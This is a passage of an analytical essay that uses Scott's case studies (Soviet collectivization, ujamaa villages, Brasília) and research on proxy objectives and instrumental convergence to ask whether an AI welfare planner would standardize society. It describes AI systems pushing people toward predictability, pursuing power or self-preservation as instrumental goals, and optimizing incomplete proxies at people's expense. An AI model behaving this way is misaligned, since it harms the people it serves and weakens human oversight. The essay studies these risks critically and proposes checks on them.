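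The policy achieved its designers' main aim, which was to get more grain for the state. The state collected about 11 million tonnes from the 1928 harvest and nearly 23 million from the smaller 1931 harvest. It exported about 5 million tonnes in 1931 and smaller amounts during the famine that followed. Most estimates of the deaths in 1932 and 1933 range from about five million to nine million, with the heaviest losses in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia.

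Peasants resisted from the start. Many slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the country lost about half its horses and cattle within five years. The secret police counted more than 13,000 rural disturbances in 1930. That March, Stalin published an article blaming local officials for going too far, and peasants took it as permission to leave the collectives. The share of households in collectives fell from more than half to less than a quarter by the summer.

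The government then resumed the campaign, and in 1930 and 1931 it deported about 1.8 million people as *kulaks*, its term for supposedly rich peasants. The peasants who remained put little effort into the collective fields. They grew much of their own food on small private plots, and some called the new system a second serfdom.

Bad information made the famine worse, partly because Stalin suspected that farmers were hiding grain they did not have. But the leadership also received reports of starvation and kept collecting grain. An August 1932 law punished theft of collective property, which could mean gleaning a few ears of wheat, with death or ten years in a camp. In January 1933 the government barred peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus to look for food. It reduced some quotas and released some grain as relief, but far too little. Historians dispute whether Stalin meant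 to starve Ukrainians in particular, but few doubt that grain seizures turned poor harvests into mass death.

Some critics of Scott also argue that the collectives were unproductive because farmers had no reason to work hard for a state that took the produce. Better knowledge of local soils would not have changed that. Collectivization is therefore weak evidence about a well-meaning planner. A planner whose objective gave real weight to human lives would have stopped exporting grain once people began to starve.

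### Ujamaa villages in Tanzania

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted many of the things a welfare objective would include. In his inaugural address in 1962, he argued that people scattered across the countryside could not have schools, hospitals, clean water or tractors until they lived in proper villages. He called his socialism, which was based on cooperative farming, *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood". Joining a village was voluntary at first, and in 1968 Nyerere wrote that nobody could be forced into one.

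By 1973 only about two million people had joined Tanzania's ujamaa villages, perhaps a seventh of the population. In November of that year Nyerere announced that everyone in the countryside had to live in a village by the end of 1976. Officials moved at least five million people in the next three years, and by 1977 the government counted about 13 million people in more than 7,000 villages.

A 1975 law set a normal minimum of 250 households per village. Officials often laid out the houses in rows beside a road, and in many districts they told each family which crops to plant and how much land to farm. A visiting official could drive in, count the houses and see who was at work in the fields. The subtitle of Scott's chapter, "Aesthetics and Miniaturization", reflects his view that the orderly look of these villages had become an end in itself.

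A count of houses did not show how far people had to walk to water, whether the nearby soil could feed 250 families, or where they had left their fruit trees. Scattered Thoughts stresses that families who moved a long way could no longer use much of what they knew about farming. They had often grown several crops together in one field, but officials preferred single crops in ridged rows, a Western practice that did worse in the local climate.

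Tanzania's cashew nut production fell from about 145,000 tonnes in the 1973–74 season to less than 20,000 tonnes a year in the later 1980s. One cause was that villagization had moved many farmers too far from their trees to look after them. A fungal disease and low official prices also reduced the crop.

The effect on food is even harder to isolate. In 1974 and 1975 the government had to import several hundred thousand tonnes of grain. Critics blamed the resettlement, which had interrupted planting in some districts. But there was also a drought, and the state paid farmers so little that many sold their maize privately or grew less. The country avoided a famine on the Soviet scale, but only with imports and foreign aid.

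Tanzanians did get some of what Nyerere had promised. Primary school enrolment rose from about a third of the age group in 1970 to more than nine-tenths in 1980, and many villages received a clinic or a water supply. A national schooling campaign might have achieved part of this without moving anyone, but building schools within reach of scattered farms would have been harder. A fair assessment would count these gains as well as the lost cashews.

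Resistance was mostly quiet. People returned to their old land or kept farming it from the new village, and some officials burned houses to stop them from going back. Resistance had turned violent at least once before the compulsory phase. On Christmas Day 1971, a maize farmer in Iringa shot dead the regional commissioner, Wilbert Klerruu, who had been promoting collective farming there.

Officials' incentives caused much of the harm. Their superiors judged them by how many people they had settled before the deadline, so they chose sites in a hurry, including some without enough water. The authorities received reports of abuses but treated them as isolated cases. Coercion also hid what farmers thought of the villages. While joining was voluntary, the government could tell from the low numbers that most farmers saw little to gain. After 1973, officials forced people to move, so the number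 of residents no longer indicated whether farmers saw any benefit.

Tanzania's villagization was only partly legibility-seeking. Even a government that knew everything about its farmers would have found it cheaper to serve them in villages, where one nurse could reach many households. Cheaper services do not explain the straight rows or the prescribed plots, which mainly made villages easier to inspect. The government also wanted more crops for export and firmer party control, so welfare was not its only aim. Even so, Tanzania is much closer than the Soviet Union to the case of a planner who tries to help.

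### Brasília

Brazil's president Juscelino Kubitschek wanted a new capital, Brasília, to draw development into the interior and show that the country was modern. Lúcio Costa drew the plan in 1957, Oscar Niemeyer designed the main buildings, and the government moved in on 21 April 1960. The site had few inhabitants, so the planners didn't have to clear an existing city.

Costa gave each activity its own zone. Most residents were to live in *superquadras*, large blocks of similar apartment buildings set among lawns. Each superquadra was to have a few thousand people and its own school or kindergarten. The designers hoped that senior officials and their drivers would live side by side. An address such as SQS 308 gives a block's location on the plan, so a stranger with a map can find it without knowing any street names.

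Brasília's design left out the street corners where Brazilians in older cities met their neighbours. According to Scattered Thoughts, the planned cities in Scott's book provided standard amounts of space and facilities but not the street life that makes a city safe and pleasant. Early residents of Brasília complained of isolation and called the condition *brasilite*, a word formed like the name of a disease.

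Costa's plan for Brasília turned the shops towards the gardens of the apartment blocks, with the service road behind. Shopkeepers in the first blocks moved their entrances to the road, where the customers were, and created a conventional shopping street. Wealthier people moved to private houses across the lake, which undid some of the intended mixing of classes.

The larger departure from the plan for Brasília was that the workers who built the city stayed. The government had expected tens of thousands of them to leave when they finished, and the planned city had no housing for them. They occupied land and demanded the right to live on it. In 1958, two years before the inauguration, the authorities responded by founding the satellite town of Taguatinga. In 1971 they removed about 80,000 people from squatter settlements to another new town, Ceilândia, whose name begins with the initials of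 the campaign to eradicate such settlements.

The planners designed Brasília for about half a million people. By 1980 more than a million lived in the federal district around it, about three-quarters of them outside the planned city. The district now has the highest score of any Brazilian state on the United Nations' human development index, although government salaries account for much of this. Many residents of the *superquadras* like living there. By these measures Brasília partly succeeded for the people it housed, and its main failure was that it housed so few of the district's residents.

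A lack of information explains the dull streets fairly well, since the architects expected people to prefer lawns to street corners. It does not explain why the plan lacked housing for the workers, because everyone involved could see them living in camps beside the construction site. The authorities had decided that the capital was for civil servants, and a more accurate model of the city would not have changed whom they wanted it to serve.

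The table gives a judgement of how much each cause contributed to the harm in the four cases.

| Case | Missing information | Officials' incentives | Coercion | Aims other than welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German forestry | Major for the loss of timber | Minor; early profits discouraged change | Moderate; foresters restricted villagers' customary uses | Major for villagers; the aim was revenue |
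| Soviet collectivization | Moderate; inflated harvest figures and ignored local conditions | Major; officials hid failures | Major | Major; the aim was to extract grain |
| Ujamaa villages | Major; poor sites and unsuitable farming methods | Major; superiors rewarded numbers settled | Major after 1973 | Moderate; export crops and party control |
| Brasília | Moderate; planners misjudged street life | Minor | Moderate; removal of squatters | Major for the workers; the capital was for officials |

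## How far the historical record supports a general rule

Scott chose all four schemes because they had gone wrong in some way. His book's subtitle is *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, and a collection of failures doesn't show how often similar schemes succeed. Suppose governments carried out a thousand projects to make their societies more legible, and ten ended in disaster. A historian who studied only those ten would find legibility in every one, even if the other 990 had made people better off.

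Scott says that a full disaster needs all four of his conditions. Studying disasters is a reasonable way to test that, because a single disaster that lacked one of them would refute it. But a necessary condition may tell us very little about when disasters will happen. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, for example, but it is just as plentiful in houses that never burn. The worry about AI is a different claim, that a planner who starts simplifying a society will probably harm it. Only a comparison of disasters with projects that went well could support that.

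A draft of Scott's *Seeing Like a State* included a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that has built dams and power stations in the American South since 1933. Scott calls it the United States' high-modernist experiment, but he cut the chapter because the book was too long. The chapter might have helped test the general rule, because it would have shown how such a plan fared in a country with elections and independent courts. On such countries, the published book contains little more than a remark that planners in liberal parliamentary societies had to negotiate with organized citizens, and that the planners' vision could then spur reform.

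### Successes and rival explanations

In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) asks why Scott opened with German forestry rather than English farming, where systematic experiments had produced a sophisticated understanding of crop rotation and soil nutrients about a century earlier. Scott could answer that English farmers tested rotations on land they managed themselves and could drop the ones that failed, which is close to the mixture of science and local practical knowledge he recommends. But that answer implies that the German mistake lay in how foresters tested their ideas, not in science or standardization as such.

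*Book Review* (2017), which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote for his blog Slate Star Codex, poses a harder challenge to James Scott's argument. Alexander lists the book's concessions: people in the old unplanned cities often died of cholera, scientific farming enormously increased harvests, and uniform measures stopped local lords from cheating. He finds it hard to see what is left of the argument. He says even the advice not to sweep away civil society and change everything at once has an exception, because Japan did both after the Meiji Restoration of 1868 and was wildly successful.

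In the 1870s, Japan's new government took many of the steps that Scott describes in other countries. It abolished the feudal domains, registered households, required everyone to have a surname, surveyed farmland, and replaced payments in rice with a money tax on the registered owner. Two details support Scott's argument. Japanese society had some power to resist, since the government cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of assessed value in 1877 after peasant revolts. Officials also turned to experienced Japanese farmers to teach better methods after having little success with Western-style farms. The government standardized its records of who owned each field but largely left farmers to decide how to work it, whereas Tanzanian officials often prescribed the crops as well.

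Alexander also doubts that lessons from peasant farming carry over to other fields. A farmer who tries a new crop sees the harvest within a year. Nobody tests a street plan or a social norm this way, so the evidence that farmers know their land does not show that old cities or customs are well designed. He adds that there are stories of people who refuse vaccines as well as stories of wise villagers, and that Scott gives no rule for telling the two kinds of case apart. The case for deferring to local practice is probably strongest where people get quick, clear feedback on what they do.

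DeLong's main complaint is that Scott repeats Hayek's argument against central planning without properly acknowledging it. This affects the scope of any general rule, because Hayek's version applies much more to governments than to firms. DeLong argues that businesses which try to eliminate their workers' practical skill usually fail and lose ground to rivals that value it. He therefore calls Scott's claim about standardization by markets "undemonstrated". Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, replied that Scott's reasons for disagreeing with Hayek are in the book, though underplayed, and are at least partly compelling. Scott gave one such reason in Cato Unbound's *Some Replies* (2010), arguing that large companies use lobbying and accumulated wealth to protect themselves from competition. Customers can drop an AI product that suits them badly if there are several suppliers, but they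 have much less protection if a government has bought one system for everybody.

Another objection is that force did most of the damage. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares Scott's four conditions to a list of wildfire causes that includes dry brush, drought, strong winds and "a committed arsonist". On this view, the book should have been primarily a critique of authoritarianism.

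Occupied Amsterdam offers a rough test of how much information mattered, because the Nazi authorities remained equally willing to use force while their information got worse. Many citizens hid Jews in the city and the countryside. According to Scott, the systematic deportations eventually broke down, and the authorities came to depend on Dutch collaborators to find people. The authorities had the records for long enough to deport 65,000 of the city's Jews. Coercion was clearly the main cause, but the case also suggests that a violent government does more harm when it can identify and locate its victims.

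Illegibility also harms people, and a book about failed plans will tend to leave them out. In *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), DeLong describes a decree of 542 in which the emperor Justinian complained that private individuals were taking soldiers into their own service. Great landlords used such men to intimidate their tenants. One tenant, Anoup, wrote to the landlord Flavius Apion begging for mercy over a debt and called himself a slave, although he was legally free. The emperor could not see what was happening on the estates, and Apion had headed part of the imperial administration himself. DeLong concludes that local arrangements protect people from the state only "sometimes".

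Scott accepts much of this. In his reply to the critics, he describes legibility as a capacity that is neither good nor bad in itself. He opens the book with a case where reshaping something for an outsider's convenience helped both sides. Beekeepers once had to drive off the bees to get at the honey, and often destroyed the colony. The modern hive has removable frames and a barrier that keeps the queen away from the honey, so the beekeeper can inspect the colony and leave it enough honey to survive the winter.

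### Age heaping and the reach of the state

Larger samples avoid the problem of hand-picked cases. In *The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013), the political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang use a common census error to measure how well states know their populations. People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number, so ages ending in 0 or 5 turn up too often, a pattern demographers call age heaping. Lee and Zhang link the accuracy of a census to the presence of the state. Where people need a birth certificate to enrol in school or claim a pension, they have a reason to know their age, and officials have a way to check it.

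Their measure, the Myers index, compares the share of people whose age ends in each digit with the tenth that one would expect:

M = ½ × (|p₀ − 10| + |p₁ − 10| + … + |p₉ − 10|)

Here p₀ is the percentage of people whose reported age ends in 0, and so on, after correcting for most populations having fewer old people than young ones. If 19 percent report an age ending in 0, 15 percent an age ending in 5, and 8.25 percent an age ending in each of the other digits, M is 14, which means that at least 14 percent of people would have to report a different last digit to make the distribution even.

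According to *Lee, Zhang*, Knowt's study notes on the pair's 2017 article, legibility helps governments limit free-riding. Anyone can use a road without paying for it, so a government that cannot tell who has paid will struggle to fund the road. The article uses age heaping to measure legibility, with 345 data points scattered across the decades since 1960. Lee and Zhang found that states with less age heaping collected more tax and provided more public goods.

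But age heaping also reflects education, and economic historians usually treat it as a measure of numeracy. *Cognition, Culture, and State Capacity*, by A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, examined both readings by comparing provinces, levels of education, men and women, and married and single people in nineteenth-century Italian censuses. Heaping tracked education and skills, but numeracy alone could not explain all the patterns, and the evidence also pointed to culture and state capacity. A country with accurate age data may therefore just have better schools, which could also explain why it collects more tax.

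*The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by recording which states had institutions such as a regular census, statistical yearbooks and population registers. But a government can create a register and then neglect to keep it up to date.

### Land, taxes and the problem of cause

Rich and stable governments can afford better records, so if records and revenue are correlated, either may be causing the other. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer combined statistics from many countries with histories of Argentina and Chile, and concluded that better information contributes to the ability to tax. Case histories can show whether better records or higher revenue came first, but two cases are too few to rule out every other explanation.

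Colonial Mexico is closer to an experiment, because the Spanish Crown gained information about the tax base from a change in technology that it had not designed to strengthen its rule. In the 1550s, miners there began to refine silver with mercury. The Crown controlled the mercury supply, so officials could estimate a mine's output from the mercury it bought. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (Garfias and Sellars 2024) uses this change to study how better information about the tax base affected political centralization. It argues that information and centralization usually reinforce each other. A ruler who can see local production can replace independent tax collectors with supervised officials, and then has more reason to invest in further information.

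Good records do not guarantee revenue. France's Napoleonic government began a cadastral survey of the whole country. *The Limits of Information Capacity (2026)* argues that the effects of such an investment may not spread beyond the local level when politics is unstable.

The clearest causal evidence comes from a randomized experiment in Liberia. In *Becoming Legible to the State*, Okunogbe used a new digital database of buildings to test different versions of a property tax notice. Including the owner's name and a photograph of the property raised the share of owners who paid from 2 percent to more than 8 percent, but only if the notice also stated the penalties for not paying. Owners apparently did not respond to knowing that the government could identify them unless it also threatened to penalize them.

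These studies make it hard to believe that legibility is generally harmful. But most of them measure taxes, which can pay for clinics or for an army. Averages are also weak evidence about the rare disasters Scott set out to explain. And a government that has a good census may not use it. The Soviet census of 1937 counted millions fewer people than Stalin's government had expected, partly because of the famine, and the authorities suppressed the results and arrested the officials in charge.

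The studies also mostly concern observation, so they provide little evidence about governments that make farmers easier to supervise by resettling them or prescribing their crops.

Registration has also helped to save lives. England had kept a national register of deaths since 1837, and during London's cholera epidemic of 1854 the physician John Snow used its addresses to trace which company supplied water to each house where someone had died. In parts of south London, the Lambeth company and the Southwark and Vauxhall company had pipes in the same streets, but only Lambeth had moved its intake up the Thames, away from the city's sewage. Snow found 37 deaths per 10,000 houses among Lambeth's customers and 315 among Southwark and Vauxhall's.

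Residents could not have discovered this from their own experience, and many did not know which company supplied them. When cholera returned in 1866, the statistician William Farr noticed in the weekly death returns that it was concentrated in the area supplied by one east London water company. The authorities warned people there to boil their water, which probably prevented some deaths. Centrally collected records showed a pattern that local practical knowledge had missed, and officials did not have to rearrange the city to collect them.

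### Would an AI planner meet the four conditions?

Every modern state already has registers and maps, so an AI planner would start with much of Scott's first condition in place. Whether it then reordered society would depend on which decisions it controlled. A system that writes the rules for claiming a benefit could require people to have a fixed address and a single employer, while one that only chooses the site of a new clinic cannot make anyone change their name or address. If the system's model handled irregular lives well, it would have less reason to impose such rules. Officials might impose them anyway, for example if a ministry bought software that worked only with standard forms. The Mexican case suggests that pressure to standardize could also grow, because a government that has benefited from better information may want more of it.

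Ideology is harder to attribute to software. An AI planner might instead start with an expectation that simple, uniform plans work best. French railway engineers had a similar expectation in the nineteenth century. They wanted lines that radiated from Paris, and they ran the one to Strasbourg straight across a plateau, away from the towns along the river Marne, at ruinous expense. The radial layout then hampered the army in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, after which the high command insisted on more lines that bypassed Paris.

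A prior differs from an ideology in how much evidence can change it. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds on a belief by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. Suppose a system starts with odds of 9 to 1 that one standard village plan works better than letting each district choose. It then receives three independent reports of failure, each three times as probable if the standard plan is worse. The odds fall to 3 to 1 after the first report, 1 to 1 after the second, and 1 to 3 after the third. A high modernist who blamed every failure on saboteurs or lazy peasants would treat the reports as uninformative and stay at 9 to 1.

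An AI planner would therefore meet the second condition in practice if it could not learn from its mistakes, whatever it expected at first. This could happen if its developers never compared its forecasts with results, or if local officials hid bad news, as they did in the Soviet Union. Its operators might also share the ideology, or have a financial interest in selling the same plan everywhere. A government could reduce the risk by trying a plan in a few randomly chosen districts and comparing the results with those in other districts, provided it was willing to abandon the plan.

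Coercive power is easier to withhold. A system that only advises farmers cannot force them to relocate, and a planner that must persuade people will find out when they dislike its ideas. In his reply to his critics, Scott treats coercion as a matter of degree. At one end he puts the Dutch in colonial Java, who classified a varied group of people as "Chinese" and gave them separate courts, schools and headmen. After about sixty years, they had come to see themselves as Chinese. At the other end he puts language, which becomes fairly standard even though grammarians can seldom enforce their rules. An AI service that spreads a common format because people find it useful would be more like a language.

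A recommendation that is formally only advice can still become binding in practice. If officials have to write a justification each time they depart from the system's recommendation, most will usually follow it. Control over money can also replace the police, since a family that depends on a payment will find it hard to refuse its conditions. In the Liberian experiment, information changed behaviour only when it came with a penalty, so an agency that wanted results would be tempted to connect a predictive system to its enforcement powers.

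AI could also remove a restraint on the use of those powers. Scott says rivalries within the state, technical obstacles and above all popular resistance keep projects of legibility from succeeding completely. Twentieth-century governments needed thousands of local officials to carry out their plans, and some of those officials delayed or quietly made exceptions. Governments would need far fewer officials if software could stop payments or cancel permits directly. Requiring a named person to approve each serious decision would restore some of this restraint, but only if that person had the time and authority to refuse.

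The fourth condition, a society too weak to resist, depends mostly on institutions outside the system. It is less likely to hold where courts can overturn a decision, newspapers can report on it, elections can remove those responsible, and people have a realistic chance to leave. DeLong notes that Tanzanian peasants limited the damage of villagization by fleeing, smuggling and working slowly. In *High Modernism made our world*, Farrell credits Scott with seeing democracy as an alternative source of information as well as a check on officials. Appeals can serve both purposes by protecting the person who appeals and showing where the model is wrong.

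Even in a country with strong institutions, people could have little chance to resist an AI planner. Tanzanian villagers could all see that the government was moving them, and their neighbours had the same grievance. A system that makes a slightly different decision about each household might harm many people without any of them learning that others were harmed too. Publishing the system's overall effects and letting people bring complaints as a group would help. A right to appeal helps much less when people cannot find out what the system decided or why.

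If Scott is right that all four conditions are necessary, reliably blocking any one of them would prevent a full disaster but not smaller failures. For example, Kubitschek was an elected president, but Brasília still had no housing for the workers who built it. For ordinary government, Scott recommends weighing each intervention's benefits against its drawbacks, which a welfare optimizer would also try to do.

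The AI deployment that most resembles the historical disasters is a single system with authority over land, housing or essential payments across a whole country, under a government that punishes dissent and treats poor results as disobedience. A system that really does optimize for welfare could still fit this description. An outbreak forecast published by a health ministry is much closer to the London death register, and a farming service whose advice people can ignore is closer to the English experiments with crops. Automated benefit decisions in democracies fall somewhere between. They can take away a family's income, but claimants have courts and votes. How closely these systems resemble the disasters depends on whether claimants can use those protections before the harm is done.

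## Why a welfare optimizer might prefer a simpler society

Whether courts and voters could restrain an AI planner matters only if the planner has some reason to simplify society. Scott's planners had an ideology. A system without one might still find a reason in its task, which is to raise welfare with imperfect information. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The best action depends on facts that the system sees poorly.
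2. The system can change society as well as study it.
3. Making people more alike is sometimes cheaper than learning how they differ.
4. The system's objective omits part of what variety is worth.
5. Nobody stops the system.

If people's needs are hard to see, variety makes the planner's mistakes larger, and a planner with enough power can reduce its mistakes by reducing the variety. Reducing variety may be good for people, since help that fits them better can be worth more than the variety they lose. It becomes a failure when the planner's objective omits much of what they lose, and the failure lasts if nobody intervenes.

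### Learning about people or changing them

Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the people who receive them. Nearly every household benefits from clean water and measles vaccine, so a planner that supplies these has little to gain from knowing how households differ. Other kinds of help have to fit the recipient. The right crop depends on a field's soil and drainage, and the right care for an elderly man depends on what his family already does for him. People may be unable to describe these things, or may prefer not to. We should therefore expect more legibility-seeking from a farming or social care service than from a water utility.

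The planner must also be able to change how people live. It could do this through official orders, but even a system that only makes predictions can influence them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports that the mere presence of an AI prediction can lead people to give up a guaranteed reward, without any social pressure. It attributes this to people treating the prediction as authoritative and bringing their choices into line with it. A system could make people more predictable in this way without aiming to. This would become legibility-seeking if the system learned to use the effect to improve its forecasts.

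According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), platforms already favour their users' more predictable reactions. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between users, so algorithms trained on behaviour learn to model them and then to promote whatever triggers them. But predictability may not be the main reason platforms promote these triggers. Outrage also keeps people on the platform, so a company that could predict every considered judgement might still promote outrage.

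Standardizing a society may or may not take less effort than learning what its people want, and AI could make both easier. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* points out that a state that asked all its citizens what they wanted would get answers too varied to use. A language model can read a million long answers, which makes learning easier. But uniform rules also become easier to enforce if software can reject every application that does not fit the form.

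### An illustration with households

This example uses invented figures to show how the premises fit together. A planner gives each household some winter fuel. Households need different amounts, and the variance of their needs (the average squared distance from the mean) is s. The planner receives a signal of each household's need, such as an answer on a form, and the signal contains random noise of variance n. A household's welfare falls by the square of the gap between what it needs and what it gets.

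If needs and noise both follow bell curves, the planner does best by choosing an amount between the signal and the average need, leaning towards the signal when the noise is small. The average squared error that remains is

s·n / (s + n)

With s = 4 and n = 4, the error is 2. If the planner moves everyone into the same type of house, s falls to 1 and the error falls to 0.8, a gain of 1.2 per household. With a much better signal, where n = 0.25, the error would fall only from 0.235 to 0.2, a gain of 0.035. With a perfect signal the planner would gain nothing from the move, so its only reason for making it is legibility.

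Suppose also that each household loses 0.5 when it gives up a house that suited it. The planner may or may not count this loss.

| Noise in the signal | Gain in accuracy | Net effect on each household | Planner that counts the loss | Planner that ignores the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4 | 1.2 | +0.7 | Standardizes | Standardizes |
| n = 0.25 | 0.035 | −0.465 | Leaves the houses alone | Standardizes |

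When the signal is poor, both planners standardize, which makes households better off. Ignoring the loss does harm only when the signal is good, because the planner that ignores it keeps standardizing after the main benefit has gone. That planner still calculates a small gain of 0.035. In practice, the expense of rehousing people would deter it from acting for so little, so ignoring the loss is most dangerous where standardizing costs the planner almost nothing.

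An objective can also include only part of the loss. A planner that counted all of the loss would standardize only if n were above about 1.5, while one that counted a fifth of it would standardize whenever n was above about 0.47. The second planner would therefore choose wrongly for every value of n in between.

The planner could also improve its signal by taking four independent readings of each household's need instead of one. This reduces n from 4 to 1, and because the formula treats s and n alike, it lowers the error to 0.8, exactly as standardizing does. Suppose the extra readings cost 0.3 per household every year, while standardizing costs the planner 2 once. The readings then cost less in total for the first six years, and standardizing costs less over any longer period. A planner with a long horizon may therefore have more reason to standardize than one that considers only the next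 year. But this assumes that people stay standardized. Brasília's shopkeepers moved their entrances back to the street, and a planner that had to keep reversing such changes would face yearly costs for standardizing too.

A further assumption is that making households look alike makes their needs alike. Suppose everyone moves into the same type of house and the planner concludes that s has fallen from 4 to 1, when it is still 4. The planner then gives too little weight to what households tell it. With n = 4, the error rises from 2 to 2.72, although the planner expects it to be 0.8. Tanzanian officials made a similar mistake when they assigned uniform plots to families whose land and skills still differed. In this case the objective omits nothing, and a planner that compared its forecasts with the results might discover its mistake.

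### Instrumental goals

Some researchers expect almost any capable agent to seek information and control. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists information, resources, self-preservation and keeping one's options open among the proposed examples. Legibility-seeking would fit this pattern, because a system can promote almost any idea of welfare more effectively if it can see people clearly and influence what they do.

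In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that the usual statement of instrumental convergence combines two claims: that certain things would be useful to have, and that agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow argues that the second does not follow from the first, because pursuing something means giving up other things. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is not at all likely to try, since the wealth isn't worth the time it would take to get. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction and adds that agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad, who also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, would not rob a bank for it even with no risk of being caught.

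This objection applies to legibility. Better information about farmers is useful to almost any planner, but a planner would not necessarily resettle them to get it. If the objective gives enough weight to what the farmers would lose, the planner will leave them where they are and accept poorer information.

Gallow finds a bias that at first looks like a preference for a predictable society. If we know nothing about an agent's desires and treat them as random draws, Gallow proves under some simplifying assumptions that the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The agent may strongly like or strongly dislike a sure outcome. A gamble over many outcomes averages the good with the bad, so it is less often the agent's favourite or its least favourite. The effect can be modest. In one example with three acts, the agent's chances of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

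The result concerns how certain an act's consequences are, not how uniform a society is. Moving millions of people into new villages has very uncertain consequences, even if the villages are easy to inspect once they exist. The Tanzanian government would have left less to chance in 1973 by letting farmers stay on their land. Gallow similarly warns that eliminating humans might leave more to chance than living alongside them, because the outcome would depend on how humans responded.

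Tarsney defends part of the original idea, concluding that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But Tarsney also shows that we often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power unless we know its ultimate goals. The idea predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The case against the welfare optimizer does not need this general theory, since we know roughly what goal its designers gave it, and the household example shows that this goal alone gives it a reason to standardize. The system also does not need to take over anything, since a housing agency could standardize its tenants with the powers it already has.

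### What the objective leaves out

Every planner has to omit something, because nobody can list everything people care about. To show when this is dangerous, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who can change the world only by giving a goal to a robot. The model has these parts:

- The world has L attributes that the human values, and more of any attribute is better.
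- Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them, so at the limit the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's goal, or proxy, depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of them.
- The robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy until it approaches the highest value possible.

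Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. To prove this, suppose the process settled at a point where some missing attribute was still above its minimum. The robot could then lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The new point would be possible and would score higher on the proxy, so the process could not have settled at the old one.

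Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that ending at the minimum may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions for a much worse result, in which the human's utility eventually falls below any given level. One condition is that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. (Mathematically, the set of possible situations at or above each level of utility must be compact.) The other is that the minimum of a missing attribute is low enough that things become very bad before the attribute stops falling.

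The condition about going too far is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, a robot could maximize some incomplete proxy while repeatedly returning the human to an acceptable level of utility. The condition typically holds when returns diminish, meaning that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses. When both conditions hold, the harm occurs regardless of which attributes the designer included and how the robot optimizes the proxy.

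The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (r), the quality of users' engagement (q), the diversity of content (d) and the well-being of the community (w). Utility is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention gives the constraint

r² + q² + d² + w² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The system begins with high diversity and well-being. The table shows one possible path, using illustrative starting values and assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

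| Stage | r | q | d | w | Proxy (r + q) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes they could put in the proxy. An early trial of such a system would therefore look like a success, since utility would in fact have risen by then.

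The same argument applies if we replace content diversity with the variety of a society. Variety makes the planner less accurate, as the household example shows, so reducing it allows the planner to raise the attributes it measures. The first theorem holds whatever the size of this gain, so an optimizer with no limit on how far it could optimize would remove variety for a gain of 0.035 as readily as for 1.2.

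But the theorems assume that the omitted attribute always competes with the measured ones, which is often untrue. German foresters who understood the soil would have had reason to protect it for the sake of the timber, whereas the villagers' fodder and firewood did compete with revenue. So an incomplete objective threatens the kinds of variety that people value for their own sake more than the kinds that make farms and forests productive. The danger to productive variety is that a planner may remove it without knowing that it is productive.

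The results also describe optimization that continues without limit, and no real agency has unlimited time or power. A limited system might stop near the midpoint of the table, where everyone is better off. If a law guarantees a minimum, for example by letting any farmer refuse to move, the omitted attribute cannot fall far. The theorems are best read as a reason to worry more about an incomplete objective as the system pursuing it becomes more powerful.

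### Measured work and unmeasured work

Economists had studied the same problem in human workers thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression in favor of the basic skills tested. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test.

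In their model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks. In one version, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. A job done with no care at all is worthless, and any bonus for speed makes the builder put all effort into speed. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable. This result holds only if the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and to divide it as the homeowner asks.

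An AI planner does not get tired, but it can move its limited budget from unmeasured goods to measured ones. The same applies even more directly to the people who depend on the planner for money. If it funds schools according to measured results, head teachers will shift lessons towards whatever it measures, and the schools will become more alike even if the planner never orders them to. Tanzanian officials responded to settlement targets in much the same way.

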